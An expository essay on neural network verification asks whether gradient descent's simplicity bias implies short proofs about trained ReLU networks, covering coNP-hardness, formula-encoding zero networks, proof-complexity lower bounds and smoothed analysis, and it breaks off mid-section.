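# Does the simplicity bias of gradient descent imply short proofs about trained networks?

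## The argument from simple networks to short proofs

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in some set. Such sets are usually infinite, and the problem is computationally hard for arbitrary networks, but trained networks are not arbitrary. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to reduce its error on training data, tends to produce networks that compute simple functions. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Some people infer that trained networks should be easy to verify, because a short proof should be enough to establish what a simple function does. This inference depends on the words "simple" and "easy", each of which has several meanings.

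### Networks, properties and certificates

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies a vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry of the result, though the last layer usually omits the ReLU. A ReLU is off and outputs zero when its input is negative. Otherwise it is on and outputs its input unchanged. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, calls a choice of on or off for every ReLU an activation pattern. Within one pattern the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, but a network with $N$ ReLUs has up to $2^N$ patterns.

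Here is a network small enough to work through by hand, with one input and two ReLUs:

$$h(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x).$$

For negative $x$, both ReLUs are off and the output is 0. For positive $x$, the output is $2x - 2x$, which is 0. So $h$ computes the zero function, the simplest function there is, although none of its weights is zero.

A property pairs a set of inputs with a condition on the output. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses a common form, in which the output $g(x)$ stays at or below a threshold $\tau$ for every $x$ in a box. Robustness of an image classifier fits this form. The box holds all images within a small distance of a given one, $g$ is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right class, and the threshold is just below zero. A violation is then an adversarial example, an input very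 close to the original that the network classifies differently.

A certificate is a string that a fixed, efficient checker can use to confirm that a given network has a stated property, and it counts as short if its length is polynomial in the size of the network. An input that violates a safety property is itself a certificate of the violation, because the checker can run the network on it. Safety is harder to certify, since the claim covers a continuum of inputs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes one format that existing tools produce, a tree of cases with a vector of numbers at each leaf. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each vector combines the known inequalities into a contradiction. Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, are complicated and can have bugs and rounding errors.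 A checker can be much simpler, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives this as the reason for producing certificates, since users then need to trust only the checker.

### Existence, search and checking

"Easy to verify" can mean that a short certificate exists, that an algorithm can find one quickly, or that a checker can confirm one quickly. A short certificate can exist without anyone knowing it, because its existence depends only on the network and the property. An algorithm may need exponential time to find a certificate, even one that fits on a page. Checking time grows with the certificate's length, so a tree with $2^{100}$ leaves is useless even if each leaf takes only a microsecond to check.

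The proof that a verifier outputs is rarely the shortest one, so a long proof is weak evidence that no short one exists. Isac and colleagues wrote algorithms that trace which deduced facts a proof uses and delete the rest. On their benchmarks, the best algorithm cut average proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

### The chain and where it can break

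Written out, the inference has three links:

1. Training favours simple functions.
2. Simple functions come with simple weights.
3. Simple weights admit short certificates.

The claim about training could fail because the bias is weak on the task. Even if the claim holds, it could still be of little use, because a function may be very simple compared with the vast number of alternatives and yet far too complicated for anyone to prove much about.

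The step from functions to weights faces a different objection, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. The network $h$ and a network whose weights are all zero agree on every input, but a verifier receives the weights and must work out the function from them. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows two networks of identical shape. One has only the weights 0, 1 and −1, and it computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it is hard to tell what it computes. Trained weights generally look like those of the second network. Training may still favour some of the settings that fit the data, for example those with low rank or small norm, even though the error it minimises does not reward them. This tendency is called implicit regularization, and it needs separate evidence.

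The last step of the argument, from simple weights to short certificates, depends on which kind of simplicity the weights have. Some kinds yield short certificates, but others make the problem no easier.

A simple function has a short description, but its simplicity doesn't limit the length of a proof that a particular network's weights implement it. A certificate consisting of the description and such a proof could therefore still be long. This approach is close to the hope behind "compact proofs", which use an explanation of a network's mechanism to shorten a guarantee about it.

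### Four meanings of "simple"

The oldest meaning of simplicity is a short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can compute it for every function, so experimenters substitute a compression measure, such as the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the function's table of outputs.

A function can also be simple in the sense that small changes in input rarely cause abrupt changes in output. Low frequency and low sensitivity both express this kind of simplicity. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, measured it by adding up how much the output changed along straight lines between pairs of training examples. Their measure averages over paths near the data, but a robustness proof has to cover every point of a box, including any rare point where the output jumps.

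Low rank and small norm are properties of the weights themselves. They are the most useful kind of simplicity for a verifier because a program can compute them from the weight matrices in polynomial time and use them to derive a bound that holds for all inputs.

Degeneracy measures how far the weights can move without changing the function. Dead neurons, duplicated neurons and rescaling all create this freedom. In $h$, for instance, replacing $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(cx)$ leaves the output unchanged for any positive $a$ and $c$ with $ac = 2$. A degenerate network is in some sense smaller than its parameter count suggests. But to use this in a proof, someone must first identify the redundancy and either show that it is exact or bound how far it is from exact.

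A network can be simple in one of these senses and complicated in another. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) criticize explanations of why networks predict well on new data for a similar shift between senses. Those explanations call both low norm and short description "simplicity", and rely on the shared name where earlier explanations relied on a theorem. The criticism also applies to proof length, because no general theorem shows that simplicity in any of the four senses implies a short certificate for a trained network.

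### The evidence for simplicity bias

Researchers already had some evidence for the bias by 2018, when Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and a single yes-or-no output. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, functions it might compute. They drew its weights at random a hundred million times and recorded the function that each draw produced. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never turn up twice. In fact some appeared orders of magnitude more often than others, and the frequent ones were those whose output table compressed well. The results fitted a bound of the form

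$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b},$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ is the approximate description length of the function and $a$ and $b$ are constants. After training on half the inputs of a simple target function, the network found simpler functions, and made fewer errors on the other half, than a learner that picked at random among all functions fitting the data.

That left open whether the simplicity bias caused the good predictions or merely accompanied them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by varying the bias in networks that use tanh instead of ReLU, where a wider spread of initial random weights weakens it. They compared networks with a spread of 1 and a spread of 8, trained both until they made no errors on 64 of the 128 inputs, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with a spread of 8 did much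 worse. Its simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times likelier than the average function, but the number of functions with description length $K$ grows like $2^K$. The bias was too weak to offset that growth, so complex functions were together more likely than simple ones.

Both experiments support the first step of the argument and count against the second. Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained simple functions from untrained networks with random weights, so the simplicity of those functions does not come from structure in the weight matrices. The experiments are also small. A checker can test all 128 possible inputs, so proof length was not an issue, and the results do not bear directly on proofs over continuous sets of inputs.

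Teney and colleagues argue that the simplicity bias does not always help. They built a method that learns a new activation function for each dataset, in place of ReLU, and compared it with ordinary ReLU networks on more than 20 datasets. For image classification the gains were small, and when the method started from ReLU it learned a smoothed version of it. On regression problems and 16 tabular datasets, the learned activations improved accuracy, and the improvement came with more complex functions. They report similar findings for tasks where a network can rely on an easy but unreliable cue, and for arithmetic tasks on which networks generalize only long after memorising the training data. The bias therefore suits some tasks but hinders others, where engineers who want accuracy have a reason to weaken it.

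The simplicity bias also depends on the amount of training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models learning as compression, in which the learner minimises the length of its function's description plus the length of the corrections needed where that function predicts the training examples badly. For a given function, the description has a fixed length while the corrections grow with the number of examples, so a larger dataset justifies a more complicated function. On images of coloured digits, the features that trained networks relied on changed with dataset size as the model predicts. On this account, a network trained on a very large dataset computes the function that minimises the total length, and that function may be complicated.

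### What is hard in the worst case

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. A question is complete for its class if every other question in the class translates into it, so a fast algorithm for that question would give fast algorithms for all the others.

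Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. Katz and co-workers announced this in 2017 along with their verifier Reluplex, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) found gaps in the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The original proof used a violating input as the certificate without showing that polynomially many digits are enough to write it down. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which records whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Once the pattern is fixed, the remaining constraints are linear, and linear programming can solve them in polynomial time. This also gave them the missing bound on the digits.

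Exact verification is the opposite problem, deciding whether the network has no violation at all, and is therefore coNP-complete. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that this hardness holds even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, using a graph problem. Each edge of a graph has a positive or negative number, and a cut divides the nodes into two groups. The weight of the cut is the sum of the numbers on the edges between the groups. The corresponding network has one input per node. For each edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, two ReLUs together compute $|x_i - x_j|$, and the output layer multiplies each result by the number on its edge and adds them up. If the inputs are 1 on one group and 0 on the other, the output is exactly the weight of the cut. The network's output exceeds zero somewhere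 if and only if some cut has positive weight, and deciding whether such a cut exists is NP-complete.

These networks count against the third link because their weights are simple by most standards. Every hidden neuron has one weight of 1, one weight of −1 and zeros elsewhere. Sälzer and Lange also found that the problem stays NP-hard when all weights and biases take just three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

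Verification can also be hard when the network's shape is restricted. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, studied deep networks with very few neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. Verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer and is coNP-complete with four, while the question is open for two and three. The layers in their construction can together magnify a small difference in the input by an exponentially large factor, which would look odd in a trained network. But a simplicity bias toward small norms would not exclude all hard cases, because Soltanalian encodes logic formulas in networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per hidden neuron, and all coefficients between −1 and 1.

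The completeness result affects whether short certificates exist, as well as how hard they are to find. If every safe network had a short certificate, verification would be in NP as well as coNP, and the two classes would be equal, which most complexity theorists do not believe. If they are right, some safe networks have no short certificate of any kind.

These hardness results don't settle the question for trained networks, because a hardness proof constructs particular networks without showing how common they are or whether gradient descent ever reaches them. Soltanalian states explicitly that the theorem is not about typical trained networks. Some cases of the problem are also easy. Sälzer and Lange note that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, and a network with one hidden layer and few inputs has few enough linear pieces to list. In *Iterated Narrow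 Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) treat robustness certification as an instance of the same problem. They conclude that limiting width does not help and that the remaining way to make the problem tractable is to restrict the network's dynamics or its parameters. The simplicity argument assumes that training imposes such a restriction.

### Four ways to bound a network

Most certificates for ReLU networks use one of four methods, and the network $h$ can illustrate all of them. Suppose we want to certify that $h(x) \le 1/2$ for every $x$ between −1 and 1. This holds with a margin of 1/2, since the output is always 0.

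The norm-product bound uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs. Each weight matrix has a spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. In $h$, the first layer has weights 1 and 2 and the second has weights 2 and −1, so each has spectral norm $\sqrt{5}$ and the product is 5, while the true Lipschitz constant is 0. Since $h(0) = 0$ and no input is further than 1 from 0, the bound gives $h(x) \le 5$. This certificate is about as short as one can be, but it is far too weak to prove the property.

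Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. For inputs between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ lies between 0 and 2, so the method bounds the output $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ between −2 and 2. This is better than 5 but still short of the target, because the method does not account for both neurons depending on the same $x$. It allows the first to take its largest value while the second takes its smallest, which no input can produce.

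Convex relaxation keeps some of that dependence. It replaces the bent graph of each ReLU by the triangle around it. If the input $s$ of a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output $z$ satisfies

$$\max(0, s) \;\le\; z \;\le\; \frac{u\,(s-l)}{u-l},$$

and Gokavarapu proves that no convex description using only those limits can be tighter. All the constraints are now linear, so linear programming can maximise the output. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the outputs of the two ReLUs in $h$. The triangle gives $z_1 \le (x+1)/2$ for the first, and $z_2 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \ge 2x$ for the second. Twice the first inequality gives $2z_1 \le x + 1$, and the average of the other two gives $z_2 \ge x$. Subtracting, $2z_1 - z_2 \le 1$. The multipliers 2, ½ and ½ are the certificate, and a checker needs only exact arithmetic to confirm it. The bound of 1 is the best this relaxation can do, and the property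 asked for 1/2.

Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting into cases. Only unstable ReLUs, whose input can be positive or negative over the set in question, need splitting. Both ReLUs in $h$ are unstable, but one split at $x = 0$ makes both stable in each case. The output is $2x - 2x = 0$ for $x \ge 0$ and $0 - 0 = 0$ for $x \le 0$, so the property holds. The certificate is a tree with two leaves. Isac and colleagues work through an example with three ReLUs that needs no split, where the whole proof is a single node with two deduced bounds and one vector of multipliers.

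The first three methods are incomplete, meaning they run in polynomial time but may fail to decide. Branch and bound is complete, but *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states that complete verification takes exponential time in the worst case. With $k$ unstable ReLUs, the branch-and-bound tree can have $2^k$ leaves, so a trained network with only a few unstable ReLUs would have a short certificate, whatever function it computed.

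A long tree can also be an artefact of a standard method, even when the function is simple and a short certificate exists. Take $n$ separate inputs and add up $n$ copies of the small network, $h(x_1) + \dots + h(x_n)$. The output is still always 0. The triangle relaxation now gives a bound of $n$, and a split on one input lowers it by only 1. To bring the bound below 1/2, every branch has to split on every input, so the tree has at least $2^n$ leaves, or more than $10^{15}$ for $n = 50$. Treating each copy separately certifies the same property with two cases per copy, or 100 cases in all for $n = 50$.

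The length of a verifier's output is thus only an upper limit on the length of the shortest certificate. Proofs that no shorter certificate exists are rare, so the comparison has to use the shortest one known. For each network, we need to know how simple the function it computes is and by which measure, how much structure its weights have, and how long the shortest known certificate is for the property in question.

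## Networks that always output zero but encode a logic formula

Some networks that output zero on every input probably have no short certificate of that fact, even though the function they compute is very simple. The sum $h(x_1) + \dots + h(x_n)$ does have a short certificate, although a standard case tree for it is enormous. But a logic formula can be encoded in a network's weights so that the output is always zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A certificate that such a network always outputs zero also proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, and some unsatisfiable formulas probably have no short proof.

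### Four ReLUs per clause

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. An assignment of values to the variables satisfies the formula if every clause has at least one true literal. Deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists is NP-complete.

Soltanalian turns such a formula into a network with one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal has the value $\ell = x_i$, or $\ell = 1 - x_i$ if negated. Each clause $C$ gets four ReLUs. Three are literal units, one per literal, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\ell_j - \tfrac12)$ and have output weight 2/3. The fourth, an overflow unit, computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(L_C - \tfrac13)$, where $L_C$ is the average of the three literal values, and has output weight −1. The network's output $g(x)$ is the sum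 of these weighted terms over all $m$ clauses.

Suppose first that every input is 0 or 1. A true literal adds 1/3 and a false one adds 0, so the literal units of a clause with $t$ true literals add $t/3$ in total. If $t$ is at least 1, the overflow unit subtracts $(t-1)/3$. Each true clause therefore adds 1/3 however many of its literals are true, and each false clause adds 0.

Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 might do better, and most of the proof goes into ruling this out. Let $\delta_j$ be the distance from the input of the $j$-th literal to the nearer of 0 and 1. The weighted literal unit equals $(\ell_j - \delta_j)/3$, which is easy to check separately for $\ell_j$ above and below 1/2. Adding the three units and subtracting the overflow unit gives the contribution of the clause:

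$$\min\!\left(L_C, \tfrac13\right) - \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3}{3}.$$

Now round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. If the rounded assignment makes the clause true, the contribution before rounding was at most 1/3. If the rounded assignment makes it false, every literal value was at most 1/2 and so equal to its $\delta_j$. Then $L_C$ equals the term being subtracted, and the contribution was at most 0. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and

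$$\max_{x \in [0,1]^n} g(x) = \frac{m - u}{3},$$

where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Soltanalian also checked the identity numerically on 18 random formulas, whose networks had between 72 and 188 ReLUs, and an exact optimizer agreed with it to within $10^{-14}$.

### Eight clauses on three variables

The smallest interesting example uses three variables and the eight clauses that contain all three, one for each pattern of negations. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false. For instance, setting all three variables to false violates only $x_1 \vee x_2 \vee x_3$. So $u = 1$, and the network, which has 32 ReLUs, reaches its maximum of 7/3 at all eight corners of the cube. At the centre of the cube every literal unit outputs 0 and every overflow unit outputs 1/6, so $g = -4/3$.

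Soltanalian pairs this network with one that encodes a satisfiable formula. Replacing the clause $x_1 \vee x_2 \vee x_3$ with a copy of another clause gives a formula that the all-false assignment satisfies, and the network's maximum rises to 8/3. The two networks have the same number of ReLUs and draw their weights from the same few values.

One more ReLU at the output turns this difference into the difference between a zero function and a nonzero one:

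$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(g(x) - \frac{m-1}{3}\right).$$

If the formula is satisfiable, $g$ reaches $m/3$ and $f$ reaches 1/3. If it is unsatisfiable, every assignment makes at least one clause false, $g$ never exceeds $(m-1)/3$, and $f$ is zero on the whole box. The eight-clause formula gives $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(g(x) - 7/3)$, which is zero on the box. Clamping each $x_i$ to the range from 0 to 1, by replacing it with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 1)$, would make the output zero for all real inputs.

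The construction uses one input per variable, but a single input is enough if the network is deep. Bournez and colleagues encode an assignment as one number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The layers extract one digit at a time and track which clauses have failed. Their hardness result for networks with four neurons per layer also applies to deciding whether a network is zero on the whole interval from 0 to 1.

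### What short certificates would imply

If all safe networks had short certificates, NP would equal coNP. This would follow even if only the formula-encoding networks that always output zero had them. To prove a formula unsatisfiable, someone could build its network in polynomial time and present the network's certificate. A checker would rebuild the network from the formula and verify the certificate. Since unsatisfiability of 3-SAT formulas is coNP-complete, every problem in coNP would then have short certificates.

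Unless NP equals coNP, some of these zero networks have no short certificate in any format, including case trees, lists of multipliers for linear inequalities and formal mathematical proofs.

The argument still allows many easy cases. The eight-clause network has a short certificate, and so does every larger network whose formula contains those eight clauses, because at least one of the eight is false under every assignment.

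If the last layer of a network has only zero weights and a zero bias, a one-line certificate is enough to prove that the network always outputs zero. The length of a certificate therefore depends on the weights, even among networks that compute the same function. An engineer with a zero network that is hard to certify cannot simply replace it with this one, because proving that the two agree means proving that the first always outputs zero.

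### Lower bounds that need no assumption

For particular proof methods, researchers have proved that some certificates must be long, without assuming anything about NP and coNP. The best-studied method is resolution, whose single rule derives "$A$ or $B$" from the clauses "$A$ or $x$" and "$B$ or not $x$". A refutation ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Refuting the eight-clause formula takes seven steps, which produce four clauses with two literals, then two with one literal, then the empty clause.

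Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in the 1980s that random formulas usually have no short resolution refutation. *Revisiting the Average Case Complexity of Multilevel Syllogistic* (Ericson, 2026) states the theorem with explicit constants and proves it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem covers formulas made of $cn$ random clauses on $n$ variables, with $k \ge 3$ literals per clause and $c \cdot 2^{-k} \ge 0.7$. For any such $c$ and $k$, there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, with probability tending to 1 as $n$ grows, the formula is unsatisfiable and every resolution refutation of it has length at least $(1+\varepsilon)^n$.

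With three literals per clause, six clauses per variable are enough, and the corresponding zero network has $24n + 1$ ReLUs. A given assignment satisfies all $6n$ clauses of a random formula with probability $(7/8)^{6n}$, so the expected number of satisfying assignments among all $2^n$ is about $0.9^n$, and the formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable for large $n$. The lower bound on proof length is harder to prove and relies on sparsity, meaning that any small group of clauses in a random formula involves many different variables.

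A random formula has no short description, so encoding it makes the weights disordered, but long proofs don't require this disorder. *Hard Clique Formulas for Resolution* (2026) points to explicit families that are also exponentially hard for resolution, such as Tseitin formulas on certain well-connected graphs with three edges at each node. A Tseitin formula has one variable per edge and requires the number of true edges at each node to be odd or even, as specified, with "odd" specified at an odd number of nodes. No assignment can satisfy the formula, because each true edge is counted at two nodes, so the counts must add up to an even number.

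That last sentence is itself a short proof. These networks compute the simplest possible function, a short program can write down their weights, and a short proof exists, yet every resolution refutation of the encoded formula is exponentially long.

More clauses can make a random formula easier to refute. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas* gives an algorithm that refutes random 3-SAT formulas in polynomial time once they have about $n^2/\log n$ clauses. According to *Random 3CNF formulas elude the Lovasz theta function*, spectral methods, which use the eigenvalues of matrices, need only about $n^{3/2}$ clauses. The zero networks for these denser formulas are much larger than the ones with $24n + 1$ ReLUs, but they usually have short certificates that an efficient algorithm can find.

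### Which bounds apply to a verifier's case tree

Network verifiers produce proofs that are case trees, like those of Isac and colleagues, which split on whether a ReLU is on or off. These are not resolution proofs, so a resolution bound applies to them only if a small tree would yield a small resolution refutation.

It does for a plain form of branch and bound on Soltanalian's networks. Suppose the verifier splits only literal units, uses each split to narrow the range of the corresponding input, and replaces every ReLU that is still unstable with its triangle relaxation. To prove that $f$ is zero, it must show that $g$ stays at or below $(m-1)/3$. Each split determines whether one input is above or below 1/2, which settles every literal unit for that variable. For unsplit variables, the triangle allows a weighted literal unit to be as large as $\ell/3$ when its true value is $(\ell - \delta)/3$.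 This removes the penalty for fractional inputs, so a clause can contribute its full 1/3 once its three literal values add up to 1.

Once a branch has fixed some variables as true or false, the clauses may force the values of others. For example, if two literals of a clause are false, the third must be true. If filling in all the forced values never makes a clause false, every remaining input can be set to 1/2. Each clause that is not yet true has at least two free literals, so its values still add up to at least 1. The relaxed output is therefore $m/3$, which is above the threshold, and the verifier has to split again.

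A branch can therefore end only where the forced values make a clause false. Such a tree can be converted into a resolution refutation that is longer by at most a factor proportional to $n$, so by the theorem of Chvátal and Szemerédi, the tree for a random formula with six clauses per variable has exponentially many leaves. Beame and colleagues draw the same conclusion for every Davis–Putnam algorithm, meaning satisfiability solvers that search by splitting on variables. The eight-clause network needs very little splitting. The triangles alone give an upper bound of 8/3, and splitting into the four cases for $x_1$ and $x_2$ lowers it to the true maximum of 7/3.

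A verifier may also split an overflow unit, which tests whether the values of three literals add up to more than 1. Such a split constrains three variables at once, so the conversion to resolution no longer works. *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* (Gläser and Pfetsch, 2023) allows much more general splits in integer programs, where the variables must be whole numbers. Each split can use any linear expression with whole-number coefficients. One branch takes the values up to some number $d$, and the other takes the values from $d + 1$ upwards.

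The main example is a program that asks for a graph with $k$ mutually connected nodes and a colouring of it with $k - 1$ colours in which connected nodes differ. No such graph exists, but for a suitable $k$, every branch-and-bound tree that proves this has at least $2^{\Omega(n^{1/6-\epsilon})}$ leaves for every $\epsilon > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables and $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. The proof turns a small tree into a small circuit of a restricted kind that could distinguish graphs with $k$ mutually connected nodes from graphs with such a colouring, and an earlier theorem by Pudlák rules out such circuits.

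That example is not a list of clauses, so it does not directly concern Soltanalian's networks. Another theorem by Gläser and Pfetsch does, because it covers random formulas with long clauses. If a random formula has $2n$ variables and on the order of $n 2^k$ clauses, each with $k \ge c \log n$ literals for some constant $c > 1$, then with high probability every tree has at least $2^{n^{\Omega(1)}}$ leaves.

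To extend the network to clauses of length $k$, replace each 3 with $k$, which gives $k + 1$ ReLUs per clause and a maximum of $(m-u)/k$. Splitting an overflow unit then corresponds to branching on whether a clause has at most one true literal or at least two, which the theorem allows. So plain branch and bound needs a very large tree on these networks, whichever ReLUs it splits. The networks still have polynomial size when $k$ is proportional to $\log n$.

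Neither result covers trees that split overflow units in the original network, whose formula has three literals per clause. They also don't cover verifiers that derive tighter ranges from combinations of constraints, or that add inequalities stronger than the triangle relaxation. Such a verifier might find shorter proofs for some of these networks, but it could not find short proofs for all of them unless NP equals coNP.

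### Could gradient descent find such weights?

One objection is that a person copied the formula into these weights and gradient descent would never do so. This has some merit, because training often includes a penalty on large weights, and the smallest weights that compute the zero function are all zero. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen et al., 2026) proves that, with a penalty on the squared weights, gradient flow on tree tensor networks converges to weights with the smallest norm among all those computing the same function. Tree tensor networks are a simplified model that combines its inputs along a tree by multiplying them together. If such a network converged in this way and computed zero, all its weights would be zero and its certificate would be one line long. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks.

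Gradient descent also provably cannot learn some targets. The standard example is parity, a function that outputs 1 when an unknown subset of its $n$ input bits contains an odd number of ones. A ReLU network whose width is proportional to $n$ can compute any parity. But no algorithm that uses only averages over the data, as ordinary gradient descent on the full dataset does, can learn the whole class of parities efficiently. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the averaged gradient carries almost no information about which one is the target.

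Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, quantify this failure. They consider a network of polynomial size trained for fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps, with a little random noise in each update. The noise can be exponentially small, and the learning rate and gradients can be as large as $2^{n/10}$. For large $n$, the trained network still fails to predict a random parity with accuracy $1/2 + 2^{-n/10}$, which is barely better than guessing.

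These theorems support the reply less than they might seem to. As Furman and colleagues point out, results of this type guarantee only that some target in the class is hard to learn, and most targets may still be easy. A more serious problem is that the theorems are about which functions gradient descent can learn, whereas the reply depends on which weights it finds. The zero function is very easy to learn, but many networks compute it, and we cannot infer from gradient descent's failure on parities which of them it would find.

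Without further conditions, the reply is false. If training starts at one of the hard zero networks and the target is the zero function, the squared error and its gradient are already zero, so gradient descent stays there unless there is a penalty on the weights.

That starting point is contrived, since it already contains the formula, but Abbe and Sandon prove a more general result about starting points chosen without knowing the target. They use stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. For any learning problem that some algorithm solves in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, some polynomial-size network with specially chosen initial weights reaches almost the same accuracy when trained this way. The initial weights make training emulate the other algorithm step by step. This method can even learn parities, because a single example carries details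 that are lost in an average over all examples.

This theorem does not directly produce a hard zero network, because it guarantees accuracy only on random inputs and a certificate has to cover every input. But it shows that being trained by gradient descent rules out very little on its own, since with the right architecture and starting point, training can carry out any efficient learning algorithm, however strange the resulting weights. Abbe and Sandon conclude that limits on what deep learning can do require further constraints. For networks that start from random weights, they conjecture that polynomial-time training fails if the target has almost no correlation with what such networks compute at the start. This conjecture, too, is about which functions training can learn. Defending the reply requires showing that training from ordinary random weights on ordinary data avoids the hard networks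 for a function it can learn. Random noise alone would not guarantee this, because Soltanalian shows that some of these networks stay hard when every weight is slightly perturbed.

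## The same networks after random noise is added to the weights

The zero networks that encode hard formulas rely on weights that fit together exactly. In each clause, the overflow unit subtracts exactly what a second or third true literal adds, and a satisfiable formula may give the network a maximum only 1/3 higher than an unsatisfiable one would. Training seems unlikely to produce such weights, because it starts from random values and usually takes the examples in random order. Soltanalian describes the hope that hard networks may depend on exact coincidences, such as matching coefficients or ReLU inputs of exactly zero, and that a little randomness would destroy these coincidences and make every network easy to verify.

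### Noise and the simplex method

Randomness does let the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming, avoid its worst cases. Linear programming means finding the largest value of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The points that satisfy the inequalities form a polyhedron. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of this polyhedron, improving the value as it goes, and a pivot rule chooses the next corner when there are several candidates. For almost every deterministic pivot rule, researchers have built polyhedra on which the method takes exponentially many steps. In practice, though, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

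Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, explained the discrepancy by studying worst-case inputs with a little random noise on top. An adversary picks an input $x$, chance adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in it, and the quantity of interest is the expected running time for the adversary's best choice:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_g\big[\,T(x + \sigma g)\,\big].$$

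Here $T$ is the running time, $g$ is a vector of standard Gaussian variables, and the entries of $x$ have a fixed scale. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if this expectation is at most polynomial in the input size and $1/\sigma$. As $\sigma$ approaches 0, the measure becomes the worst-case running time. When $\sigma$ is very large, the noise outweighs the input and the measure becomes an average over random inputs.

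Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity. Intuitively, noise rarely leaves a corner of the polyhedron nearly flat, and the walk should make reasonable progress around corners that are not too flat. Their first bound on the number of steps was of order $\sigma^{-30} d^{55} n^{86}$ for $d$ variables and $n$ inequalities. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, lowered the bound to order $\sigma^{-1/2} d^{11/4} (\log n)^{7/4}$ and showed that no pivot rule can have a much better dependence on $\sigma$. They write that, on the usual reading, bad inputs for the simplex method depend on "very brittle small-scale structures". If hard networks were brittle in the same way, noise would make them easy too.

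### Whole-number problems

Noise helps less reliably when the variables must be whole numbers. In *Typical Properties of Winners and Losers in Discrete Optimization*, Beier and Vöcking added noise to the objective or to some of the constraints of problems with yes-or-no variables. They proved that such a problem has polynomial smoothed complexity, under a slightly more permissive definition, if and only if some algorithm, possibly randomized, solves it in pseudopolynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the values of the numbers rather than in how many digits they have.

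The knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, passes this test. Its instances are hard only when the numbers have many digits. If there are $n$ items and their values are noisy, the best set beats the runner-up by at least $\varepsilon/(2\varphi n)$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varphi$ is proportional to $1/\sigma$. A few leading digits of each value are then enough to identify the best set, and the problem with shortened numbers is easy. The same approach works for any fixed number of constraints.

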